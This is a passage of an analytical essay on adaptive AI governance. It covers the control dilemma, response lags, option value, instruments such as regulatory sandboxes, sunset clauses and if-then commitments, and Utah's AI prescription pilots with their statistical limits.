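# What adaptive and iterative AI governance assumes about the future

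## What is adaptive AI governance, and why prefer it to prediction?

Adaptive AI governance means that lawmakers, regulators and developers set rules for artificial intelligence that they expect to revise as evidence arrives, instead of fixing rules in advance based on a forecast of what the technology will do. It includes laws that expire, supervised trials of new products, the release of AI models in stages, and promises that tie safeguards to what a model can do. The idea took shape in the 1970s and 1980s in arguments over pesticides, nuclear power and air pollution, and much of the present case for it, including its weak points, dates from then.

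### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that steering a technology requires knowing that it does or will do harm while it can still be changed. These two conditions seldom occur together. In the early years engineers can easily alter a design, but the need for change "cannot be foreseen" because the technology's effects on society hardly exist until many people use it. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested in the technology and customers have arranged their lives around it, so both will resist a change.

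Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. Collingridge recommended flexibility over better forecasting, which meant preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct, keeping several options open, and avoiding decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. The warning signs were long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which Collingridge found in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Collingridge also objected that forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to match. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply and demand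 rises, so the forecast proves accurate even though it was never a good reason to build.

This advice concerns the technology at least as much as the rules about it. A regulator can keep a rule easy to amend while the technology it governs becomes hard to change. AI does not look especially flexible on Collingridge's indicators. For example, developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

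Experience since 1980 has been better than the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article reviewing forty years of environmental and safety regulation, credits industrial democracies with controlling a good many technological risks. Often the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the causes of disaster were harder to trace, but a limited number of competent organisations could build layers of precaution into their equipment and routines. Problems have persisted where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, and where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three descriptions.

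### From forests to air quality standards

While Collingridge was working on the dilemma, a group around the ecologist C. S. Holling was testing a way to live with it. Their book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, appeared in 1978. *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a digest for executives from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, explains the reasoning. Canadian foresters had sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, which saved the timber and the jobs that depended on it. But years of spraying also left the forest more vulnerable to new outbreaks. By then the public had turned against the chemicals, and the ways out were few and costly. Holling's group saw the same pattern in river diversions and fire prevention. Managers choose a remedy based on little information, spend heavily on it, grow committed to it, and lose their other options.

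The group held that no study done beforehand could list most of the consequences of such a programme, and proposed a cycle of workshops and data collection instead. A small core of analysts and specialists met the managers in a workshop and built a rough computer model of the forest or valley. The specialists then collected the data that the model lacked, and everyone came back to revise it. A major project took about a year and three workshops, after which the managers chose a policy and kept monitoring and adjusting it. A surprise did not count as a failure if the managers used it to improve the policy. The group also insisted that the budget include the cost of monitoring and later repairs from the start.

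Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, developed a similar instinct into a general theory of risk. A few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, in the letter *Trial Without Error* (1979), he attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes, arguing that people who make no errors learn nothing. He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm before it occurs, with resilience, which means building the capacity to recover from harm and learn from it. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that resilience is usually better, but accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale.

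Wildavsky and Wildavsky describe in *Risk and Safety* what each strategy requires. To anticipate well, a regulator has to know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and what remedy will work without making things worse. Relying on resilience takes less foresight but much more capacity, because a society needs a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisational capacity, to use on problems that nobody foresaw. The 1979 letter already conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload the ability to respond, and suggested guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. Much of the current debate is about whether any of AI's risks are among these.

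Wildavsky and Holling described how institutions ought to learn. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched the US federal record to see how often institutions do. They defined planned adaptation as officials committing beforehand to review an existing policy from scratch and making a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review. They found 32 initiatives that reportedly revisited existing rules, most of them in environment, health and safety. They immediately excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the initiative or that it had changed anything of substance. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies had changed rules without collecting evidence, while others had collected evidence and changed nothing. The highway safety agency, for example,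 published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

Five programmes passed, covering air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The fullest case is air pollution, where Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind its main air quality standards every five years. For airborne particles, the agency first regulated the total amount in the air, with visible black smoke in mind. Later studies linked the health damage mostly to smaller particles, so the agency moved its limit to those under 10 micrometres across, and afterwards to 2.5. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. The agency fell behind the five-year schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it did revise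 the standard to follow the evidence, and most of the 32 programmes could not show that they had done the same.

McCray and colleagues add that if everyone takes a rule to be permanent, people have little reason to pay for research on whether it works. Setting a date to reconsider the rule creates demand for that research.

### The case for applying it to AI

Reuel and Undheim (2024) apply the environmental idea to AI in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*. They describe traditional governance as slow, static and limited to a few actors, and adaptive governance as fast, evolving and open to many. In business, the same idea is called agility. At the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga called for continuous rather than periodic oversight in *Agile AI governance*, though one of them is an executive at the technology firm Cognizant and the article uses Cognizant's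 own monitoring product as an example.

The case for adaptive governance starts from the difficulty of forecasting AI. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often cannot predict which abilities a new model will acquire, and they consider anything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030. Between the first edition of their report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard for the first time, and several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such a wide range of plausible scenarios is a poor basis for a detailed statute, even though it does not show that past forecasts failed.

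The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, shows what can happen to such a statute. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with duties that depended on how risky each use of AI was. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and the large general-purpose models behind such products fitted none of the risk tiers because they have no single use. Legislators had to add provisions for them halfway through the negotiations. Reuel and Undheim note that they could do this only because the text was still open. If the models had become widespread after enactment, the law might have failed to cover them almost entirely. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* goes further and calls the search for lasting rules a fantasy because, it argues, AI evolves unpredictably.

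The Act can also be cited as an example of adaptive governance, though. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) lists its provisions for helping regulators learn, including codes of practice, supervised trials and testing in real conditions, and describes the law as potentially one of the more adaptive in European digital regulation. Most laws probably mix the two approaches.

A second worry is that early rules will aim at the wrong thing. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two scholars of technology regulation, write in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) that when the first steam trains ran, the authorities feared passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They give no source for this story. The particle standards are a better-documented example of the same mistake, since regulators began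 with the smoke they could see. In *On the Shoulders of Others*, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger also warn that harmonising rules internationally before anyone is clear about ends and means can lock many countries into an inefficient method or the wrong goal.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also observe that regulations are hard to agree on and that institutions value stability, so rules tend to stay the same even when the evidence changes. A mistaken forecast written into law may therefore do harm long after people have stopped believing it.

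None of this justifies doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a version of Collingridge's, in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reply that this is a false choice because it assumes regulators can act only once. Waiting shapes the technology's course too. A government can pass modest rules now, collect evidence on how they perform, change them, and get better at learning over time. This is the strongest argument for adaptive governance, and by September 2026 *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) was recommending the approach as the default for emerging technologies in general. It still treats extreme risks separately, including through scenario planning before any such risk appears.

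The evidence for adaptive governance also suggests that it may be hard to carry out. If rules outlast their reasons because institutions dislike reopening them, institutions may dislike reopening adaptive rules too. Planned adaptation took hold in only five of 32 programmes, and McCray and colleagues found that the push for it had come from outside the agency. Reuel and Undheim name other drawbacks, including uncertainty for firms and the risk that industry will capture a process that is always open to revision.

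### Four instruments

Adaptive AI governance mostly takes the form of four instruments, and describing them requires a few terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download, so its developer cannot recall the copies. A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network.

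A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product for a limited time, often while the regulator relaxes some of the rules. The firm gets early access to a market, and the regulator gets to see how the product behaves before settling how to treat it. (Engineers use "sandboxing" for something different, namely restricting what an AI system can reach or alter in the outside world.)

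A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Without such a clause, a law usually stays in force until the legislature repeals it.

In iterative deployment, developers release AI systems in steps and use what they learn from each step to make the next one safer. Much of their evidence comes from the public's use of the product.

An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability, called a capability threshold, and to delay if the safeguards are not ready. Companies typically make these promises in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

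A large part of these instruments' appeal is that regulators can use them without predicting when AI will gain a particular capability. But they still depend on some things being true of the future. Problems must become visible to someone early enough to leave time for a response, someone must then respond, and the mistake must still be reversible. Each of these is an implicit forecast, a claim about the future that a policy depends on but does not state. Which of these forecasts does each instrument depend on, and how well do they hold for AI?

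## What must be true of the future for adjusting later to work?

Advocates of adaptive governance sometimes say openly that they do not rely on a forecast. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), for example, offers ministries, courts and regulators a framework that should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates. The framework begins with a monitoring function meant to detect when new forms of harm or dependency become plausible. A ministry that adopts it still relies on a forecast, but about its own ability to notice trouble and respond in time rather than about AI.

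How demanding that forecast is depends largely on how much is lost by reacting late and on the value of being able to reverse a decision. Economists have studied both for decades.

### The timing condition

Suppose that a danger gives some sign of itself before it does lasting harm. Warning time is the period between the first detectable sign and harm that nobody can repair. Within that period someone has to notice the sign, decide what to do, and put the decision into effect. Adjusting later can work only if

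detection time + decision time + implementation time < warning time.

The sum on the left is the response lag. Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, since a timely response may still be wrong.

The economist Milton Friedman made almost the same division in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948). He separated three lags: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. If these lags were long and variable, stimulus meant to end a slump might arrive after the recovery had begun and make the economy's swings worse. AI rules run a similar risk of taking effect after the situation they were written for has passed. Some of them use how much computing power went into training a model to decide what its developer must do about risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve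 a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which may make thresholds based on training less effective.

Friedman also observed that the recognition lag could be negative, since a government able to forecast accurately would act before the need arose. He thought forecasters' record too poor for this and preferred a prompt reading of the present. Advocates of adaptive governance prefer much the same, but recognizing a problem then takes time, which leaves less of the warning period for a response. Friedman's own solution was an automatic response, in which tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise as soon as people lose their jobs, without any official having to diagnose a recession. If-then commitments partly follow this idea, although a developer still has to find out what its model can do before the "then" part applies.

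The length of a governance lag also depends on what counts as a response. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on AI-controlled robots and their effects on work, counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Even this standard is lenient for present purposes, because a formal review protects nobody until it leads to action. Liu adds that a short measured lag means little if regulators respond quickly to the deployments they can see but reporting covers only a small share of those that exist.

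The timing condition differs from the familiar complaint that technology moves faster than law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses that complaint as an inequality, in which the time between consequential changes to AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess them and respond. This is often true. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that the inequality does not establish that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the change and a developer can postpone deployment until an adequate response is ready.

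Whether adjusting later works depends on how the response lag compares with the warning time for a particular danger. A law that takes three years to pass may be fast enough for a harm that builds up over ten. It would be too slow for the spread of a dangerous hacking ability from closed models to open-weight ones, where the UK government's AI Security Institute has measured a gap of four to seven months. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticises most policy frameworks because they "assume we have time to adapt gradually". That assumption is a forecast about warning time, and it may be right for some AI risks and wrong for others.

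### What a delay costs

Damage often builds up gradually, so a late response can still help, but the damage grows in the meantime. Exposure here means whatever spreads the harm, such as the number of people using a faulty product or the number of copies of a malicious program. If exposure doubles every d months, a response lag of L months multiplies it by 2^(L/d). Over an 18-month lag, exposure grows 8-fold if it doubles every six months and 64-fold if it doubles every three. Halving the doubling time squares the multiplier, so an institution facing growth twice as fast must respond in half the time to keep the damage at the same level.

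The British response to Covid-19 illustrates how much harm a short delay can do. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, limited testing hid the spread of the virus at first, but by 13 March 2020 it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than previously estimated. The government issued advisory restrictions on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. Modelling suggests that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000, or 48% according to the Inquiry's *Module 2 report*. The Inquiry also concluded that if restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

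It is less obvious what is doubling in AI than in an epidemic. The usual candidate is the "time horizon" of AI models, as estimated by METR, a non-profit that tests them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at around seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that rate it would grow about sixfold in 18 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, though the horizons themselves were much less certain.

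In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that such benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure has grown more slowly than the extrapolations. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

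A time horizon does not measure exposure, because a model that can work unaided for twice as long does not necessarily do twice the damage. Exponential growth also cannot continue forever, since a product that a tenth of the population already uses cannot grow to 64 times as many users. The formula is best used to identify assumptions that few regulators state. For example, a regulator who reviews a rule every two years and could tolerate a fourfold increase in exposure between reviews is assuming that exposure will not double more than once a year.

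### Option value

The other half of the problem is that some decisions are hard to reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently worked out how to account for this. Henry's example was a proposed ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. If planners build the road and later learn that people prize the forest, they can't undo the loss, but if they wait and learn that few people care, they can still build. Keeping the forest therefore has a value beyond its expected benefits, called option value, because it leaves both choices open while information arrives.

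Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will take irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are not averse to risk. The argument for keeping options open therefore depends on expecting to learn something useful. It applies most clearly to all-or-nothing choices like the road. When planners can choose how much to build, economists have found that the prospect of learning does not always favour building less.

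Advocates of adaptive governance rely on option value when they propose to release a product now and withdraw it later if necessary. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a meaningful decision to make when the time comes. A regulator who promises to "revisit" a product but has no legal power to withdraw it does not have an option in this sense.

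### A worked case

In an illustrative example, a product gives society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it does damage of 120, or 15 if it is withdrawn after the first period.

| | Harmless | Harmful, withdrawn after period one | Harmful, left on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Damage | 0 | 15 | 120 |
| Net result | 20 | −5 | −100 |

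Let q be the probability that, if the product is harmful, someone sees the harm and acts on it by the end of the first period. The expected value of releasing the product is then

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × [q × (−5) + (1 − q) × (−100)] = −4 + 19q.

Not releasing it is worth 0. With no chance of a response, release loses 4 on average, and a sensible regulator would refuse. With a certain response, release is worth 15, and all of that gain comes from being able to change course. Release breaks even when the chance of a response is 4/19, or about 0.21. This is fairly encouraging for adaptive governance, because institutions could miss or ignore the harm in more than three cases out of four and release would still be better on average than not releasing.

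However, comparing release with zero overstates the case for releasing now. Suppose that laboratory testing during the first period would show for certain whether the product was harmful, without anyone using it. The regulator could then wait and allow the product in the second period only if it was safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Releasing now is better than waiting only if q is above 0.63.

The result also depends heavily on how much withdrawal reduces the damage. If the damage is 120 either way, withdrawing a harmful product only loses the second period's earnings, so nobody would do it, and release is worth −4 however good the monitoring. If withdrawal still leaves damage of 90, release breaks even only if the regulator always detects the harm and always acts. Delay can make withdrawal useless even if the product doesn't change. Damage of 15 that doubles every six months reaches 120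 after 18 months, and by then withdrawal prevents none of the harm, though early withdrawal would have prevented most of it.

### Why the conditions multiply

In the example, q is the probability that someone sees the harm multiplied by the probability that someone with the power to act then does so. If people see the harm half the time and act in 40% of those cases, q is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and release is the slightly worse choice, even though neither figure looks disastrous alone.

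The product, q, can never be larger than its smallest factor. If institutions act on only 20% of the harms they know about, then even with perfect monitoring q is 0.2 and the release still loses money. Better evaluations would not change that result, so a government in that position would do better to find out why its officials do not act. The US highway safety agency had this problem, as it apparently did not use its studies of past rules. Adding conditions also lowers q. Three conditions that each hold 60% of the time give a q of about 0.22, at which the release barely breaks even, and a fourth lowers it to 0.13.

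Strictly, each factor is a probability given that the earlier ones held, and the factors may well be related. When a harm injures identifiable people who are shown on television, it is easy to see and to act on. Diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI, may be hard to see and hard to act on. The average q across all harms could therefore look acceptable even if q were close to zero for some important class of harms.

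### Learning by releasing and learning by waiting

Whether to release a product in order to learn about it depends on where the learning comes from. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, set up a two-period model in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of society that has adopted AI. If adoption is reversible, full release pays whenever

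b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0,

where b is the benefit per period, d the damage, μ the probability of harm, and δ the weight on the second period. The first part, b − μd, is what society expects to gain or lose at once. The rest is the benefit of carrying on if AI turns out to be harmless. With a benefit of 10, damage of 40, a 30% probability of harm and equal weight on both periods, release loses 2 in the first period and gains 7 in the second. The early loss is, in effect, the price of the information.

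This is a reasonable argument for releasing AI early, but it depends on strong assumptions. At full adoption, the planner in the model is certain to discover the harm and withdraws the technology immediately, with no further damage. In the terms of the worked case, q is 1. When Gans makes adoption irreversible, a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should sometimes slow down, while one who expects it to be harmful may still want a limited release to learn more.

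Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach the more cautious conclusion that adoption should be gradual. In their model, society learns about the risks over time whether or not it adopts the technology. If damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, adoption should even be slower for a technology that improves faster. Gans traces much of the difference to the assumption about learning. Waiting wastes time if society can discover the harm only by using the technology, but if laboratories can find it, early release takes a risk to get information that was available more safely.

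Both kinds of learning probably matter for AI. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a model where a firm can never scale a technology back down. In this model, the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may expand in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Going more slowly has option value because bad news may come later, and some side effects appear only with time, however many people are using the product. The result holds even if the firm knows more than the regulator about the dangers. But the model assumes that the regulator can observe how far the firm has scaled up and can enforce the cap perfectly. Whether a real regulator could do so is part of what adaptive governance has to forecast.

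Learning from a laboratory or a small trial also requires the trial to resemble the real case. Gans thinks this is a reasonable assumption where the same process operates in both, as with building materials or many drugs. The assumption is harder to justify where people change their behaviour in response to AI. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but have broader effects once everyone is using it. In such cases the regulator learns little from a trial that finds no harm, and may be worse off treating it as proof of safety than never having run it.

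### Irreversibility on both sides

Refusing a release can do permanent harm, just as releasing can. If a patient dies while a useful diagnostic tool awaits approval, approving it later can't help that patient. If not releasing the product in the worked case did a lasting harm of 3, release would break even at a q of about 0.05. With a lasting harm of 5, release would be the better choice even without monitoring.

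Rules can also have lasting effects. Gans cites research in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability, and some of the devices that nobody developed may never appear. The Centre for Future Generations warns that the EU's AI Act will be hard to amend if it proves premature. Firms cannot recover the money they spent complying with a mistaken rule when the legislature repeals it.

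Making rules easier to change reduces some of these costs and raises others. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that most investment spending is irreversible but that firms can delay it while they wait for information, so uncertainty about future conditions strongly discourages it. A rule that is always open to revision gives firms one more reason to wait. Option value therefore favours risking whichever mistake is easier to undo, whether that is regulating or not regulating, and judging which that is requires a forecast.

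### Bringing the forecasts into the open

In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) looked for a different kind of hidden assumption. He reviewed national AI strategies, bills and technical literature, and identified four beliefs that policymakers seldom questioned: that AI is "intelligent", that more data makes for better AI, that states are in a race to develop it, and that engineers can build ethics into it. He accepts that any policy for a new technology needs some assumptions. The belief that all AI systems are liable to bias, for instance, has been useful because it keeps policymakers from neglecting the possibility. An assumption becomes dangerous when nobody remains willing to hear evidence against it.

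Chatham House recommends labelling assumptions as assumptions, asking whose interests they serve, and working out what would happen if they were false. For example, a government whose policy depends on AI improving at a steady pace should consider what would happen if progress flattened. Since 2023, it has looked more urgent to ask what would happen if AI improved faster than expected. Holland Michel's counterpoint to the first belief was that AI could only imitate narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks. That claim has held up poorly, which is perhaps the best evidence for his advice to test assumptions. The British government now does something similar with *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of imagined futures from its science office, GO-Science. Officials use the scenarios to stress-test policies, and GO-Science stresses that they are not predictions.

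Most such exercises vary what AI will be able to do. Given the argument above, they should probably also vary what institutions will be able to do. Each of the four instruments depends on five forecasts, though in different forms.

| Instrument | Observability | Warning time | Action | Reversibility | Likeness of the trial to the real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Harm shows up during the trial, among a limited number of customers | The trial yields results before similar products spread outside it | The regulator uses the results to change a rule or stop a product | Ending the trial stops the harm, and the firm can compensate customers | The trial's firms, customers and conditions resemble the wider market |
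| Sunset clause | Evidence on how the law works is available by the expiry date | No serious harm outruns the law before that date | Legislators weigh the evidence, and neither renew by habit nor let the law lapse through deadlock | Changing the law or letting it lapse undoes most of a mistake | Conditions while the law was in force resemble those to come |
| Iterative deployment | Use by the public brings problems to the developer's attention | Problems with one model appear before a much more capable one is in use | The developer fixes, delays or withdraws a model despite the commercial cost | The developer can still correct or recall what it has released | The next model fails in ways that the present one has already shown |
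| If-then commitment | Evaluations reveal that a model has reached the threshold, or is close to it | Safeguards can be ready before the capability does serious harm | The company keeps its promise even when rivals do not | Holding the model back still prevents the harm | The model performs in tests as it would in real use |

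## What do regulatory sandboxes assume?

The regulatory sandbox began in British finance. In 2014 the Chancellor asked the government's chief scientific adviser to review financial technology. According to the government case study reposted in DevelopmentAid's *UK ‘regulatory sandbox’ helps fast-track safe fintech innovation*, one of the review's key ideas was to let firms test new services safely before fully launching them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, opened the sandbox in 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports that 57 countries had one by 2022.

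In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) measured how the FCA's scheme affected the firms in it, using differences in entry dates to separate the scheme's effect from general trends. Firms raised 15% more capital after they entered, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive, and they patented more. Hellmann and colleagues found some benefits to non-participants.

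These results are a fair test of one of the scheme's aims, because governments set up sandboxes partly to help start-ups raise money. But they do not measure harm avoided. An investor may back a firm because the regulator admitted it, whether or not its product is good for customers, and a firm can survive by selling a bad product at a profit. To measure harm avoided, a researcher would have to compare complaints and losses among customers of admitted firms with those among customers of similar firms outside the sandbox, and count the products the regulator stopped during trials.

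### From application to changed rule

The US state of Utah publishes its sandbox agreements, so its scheme is convenient to follow step by step. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* lists five things an applicant must show: the technical skill to run the product, enough money to meet its obligations, benefits to consumers that outweigh the risks, a workable plan for monitoring those risks, and a trial limited in size and length to match the risks. The company then signs an agreement with the office and the agency that regulates its field. The agreement specifies the rule to be relaxed, the number and kind of people who may use the product, the safeguards, what the company must tell users, and what it must report.

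The office audits the company during the trial and can end the agreement at any time. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. After that, the ordinary rules apply again unless someone has changed them. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that only the legislature, or the responsible agency through its own rulemaking, can change a rule for everyone.

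In the European Union, sandboxes are meant more to clarify the rules than to relax them. The AI Act ties each trial to a written sandbox plan, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a note for the European Parliament's research service. At the end, the company receives an exit report, which is supposed to ease the formal assessment that high-risk systems need before sale. The company stays fully liable for any damage to third parties during the trial (Shaping Tomorrow, *The Empty Sandbox*, 2026).

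The admission tests select firms with money, skill and a monitoring plan, so a trial shows only how firms of that kind behave. If the regulator changes a rule because of the trial, the new rule will also cover firms that would have failed the tests. The regulator is therefore assuming that the rest of the market will be about as careful as the volunteers, or that the new rule will force it to be.

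### Who has an AI sandbox

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act required each of the 27 member states to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. A year before that date, according to a count Marcelin reports, only Spain had one running. Five countries were building theirs, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced nothing. (These figures add up to 26, so one country is missing.) A table in *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists many members as having already set one up, but it may include pilots and other early schemes.

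In June 2026 the EU postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027, in a regulation that also delayed several of the Act's other duties. Shaping Tomorrow, a forecasting firm, attributes the delay to a lasting shortage of capacity, but also gives the opposing view that countries are simply at an early stage and that Luxembourg has now joined Spain in having a credible programme. The original proposal for the regulation included an EU-level sandbox that the Commission's AI Office would run from 2028, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

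Britain has had AI sandboxes for several years. Its medicines regulator opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in 2024, and in October 2025 the government proposed an "AI Growth Lab" that would relax rules across several sectors. In the United States, individual states are creating the sandboxes. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware as having created their own frameworks.

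A state can waive only its own laws. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), law professor Sara Gerke says Utah's medical pilots leave open whether the software is a medical device that needs federal clearance. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's pilots therefore also assume that the FDA, which is not a party to the agreement, will continue to stay out.

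### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a 12-month pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system chooses from a short list of creams and gels and cannot prescribe pills. It turns away or refers patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

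*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes how oversight loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. For up to 500 patients in the next stage, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample every month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral. (ASCO AI in Oncology gives different review intervals, but the state's account agrees with Lund's.) To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

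Suppose the pilot goes perfectly and no patient comes to harm. How much would that prove? If the true probability of harm is p for each patient, the chance of seeing no harm among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the bound is

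p ≈ 3/n.

| Cases with no harm seen | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | People harmed per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A system that harmed none of its first 500 patients could therefore still harm as many as 600 people if 100,000 go on to use it. The row for 1,250 matches the first two stages of another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion Health renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made Legion's stages larger than Nolla's, at 250 and then 1,000 requests, and set stricter agreement thresholds of 98% and 99%.

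The bound is an upper limit, and the real rate of serious harm from acne creams is probably far below it. The evidence for this comes mostly from decades of prescribing, and the trial adds rather little. If the true rate of some harm were one in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of 500 patients would have it, but about 100 cases would be expected among 100,000 patients.

Even the 0.6% bound is somewhat too low. Two physicians check everything the first 100 patients receive, so a lack of harm among them shows that the AI and two physicians are safe together. If the 500 include those 100, only 400 patients test the AI's decisions without a physician's prior approval, and the bound rises to 0.75%. The first stage is more useful for measuring how often the physicians overrule the system, because this happens much more often than harm and can be seen in a small sample.

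The pilot's procedures for handling problems are better than its statistics. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report immediately returns the system to full review by physicians. Under the timing condition, this is a very short response lag. A missed benchmark also stops the advance to the next stage. If officials do nothing, oversight stays at its current level and the agreement expires in October 2027, so the scheme does not depend on anyone deciding to act. However, these protections last only as long as the trial, and they take effect only after somebody notices a harm.

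### Slow harms, changed products and shared models

A sandbox relies on harm appearing during the trial and among a small number of people. Nolla's first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so it could reach the lightest level of oversight after 12 weeks if it met its targets. A side effect that took six months to develop would then appear too late to affect the decision to reduce oversight, though it might still be discovered before the pilot ended.

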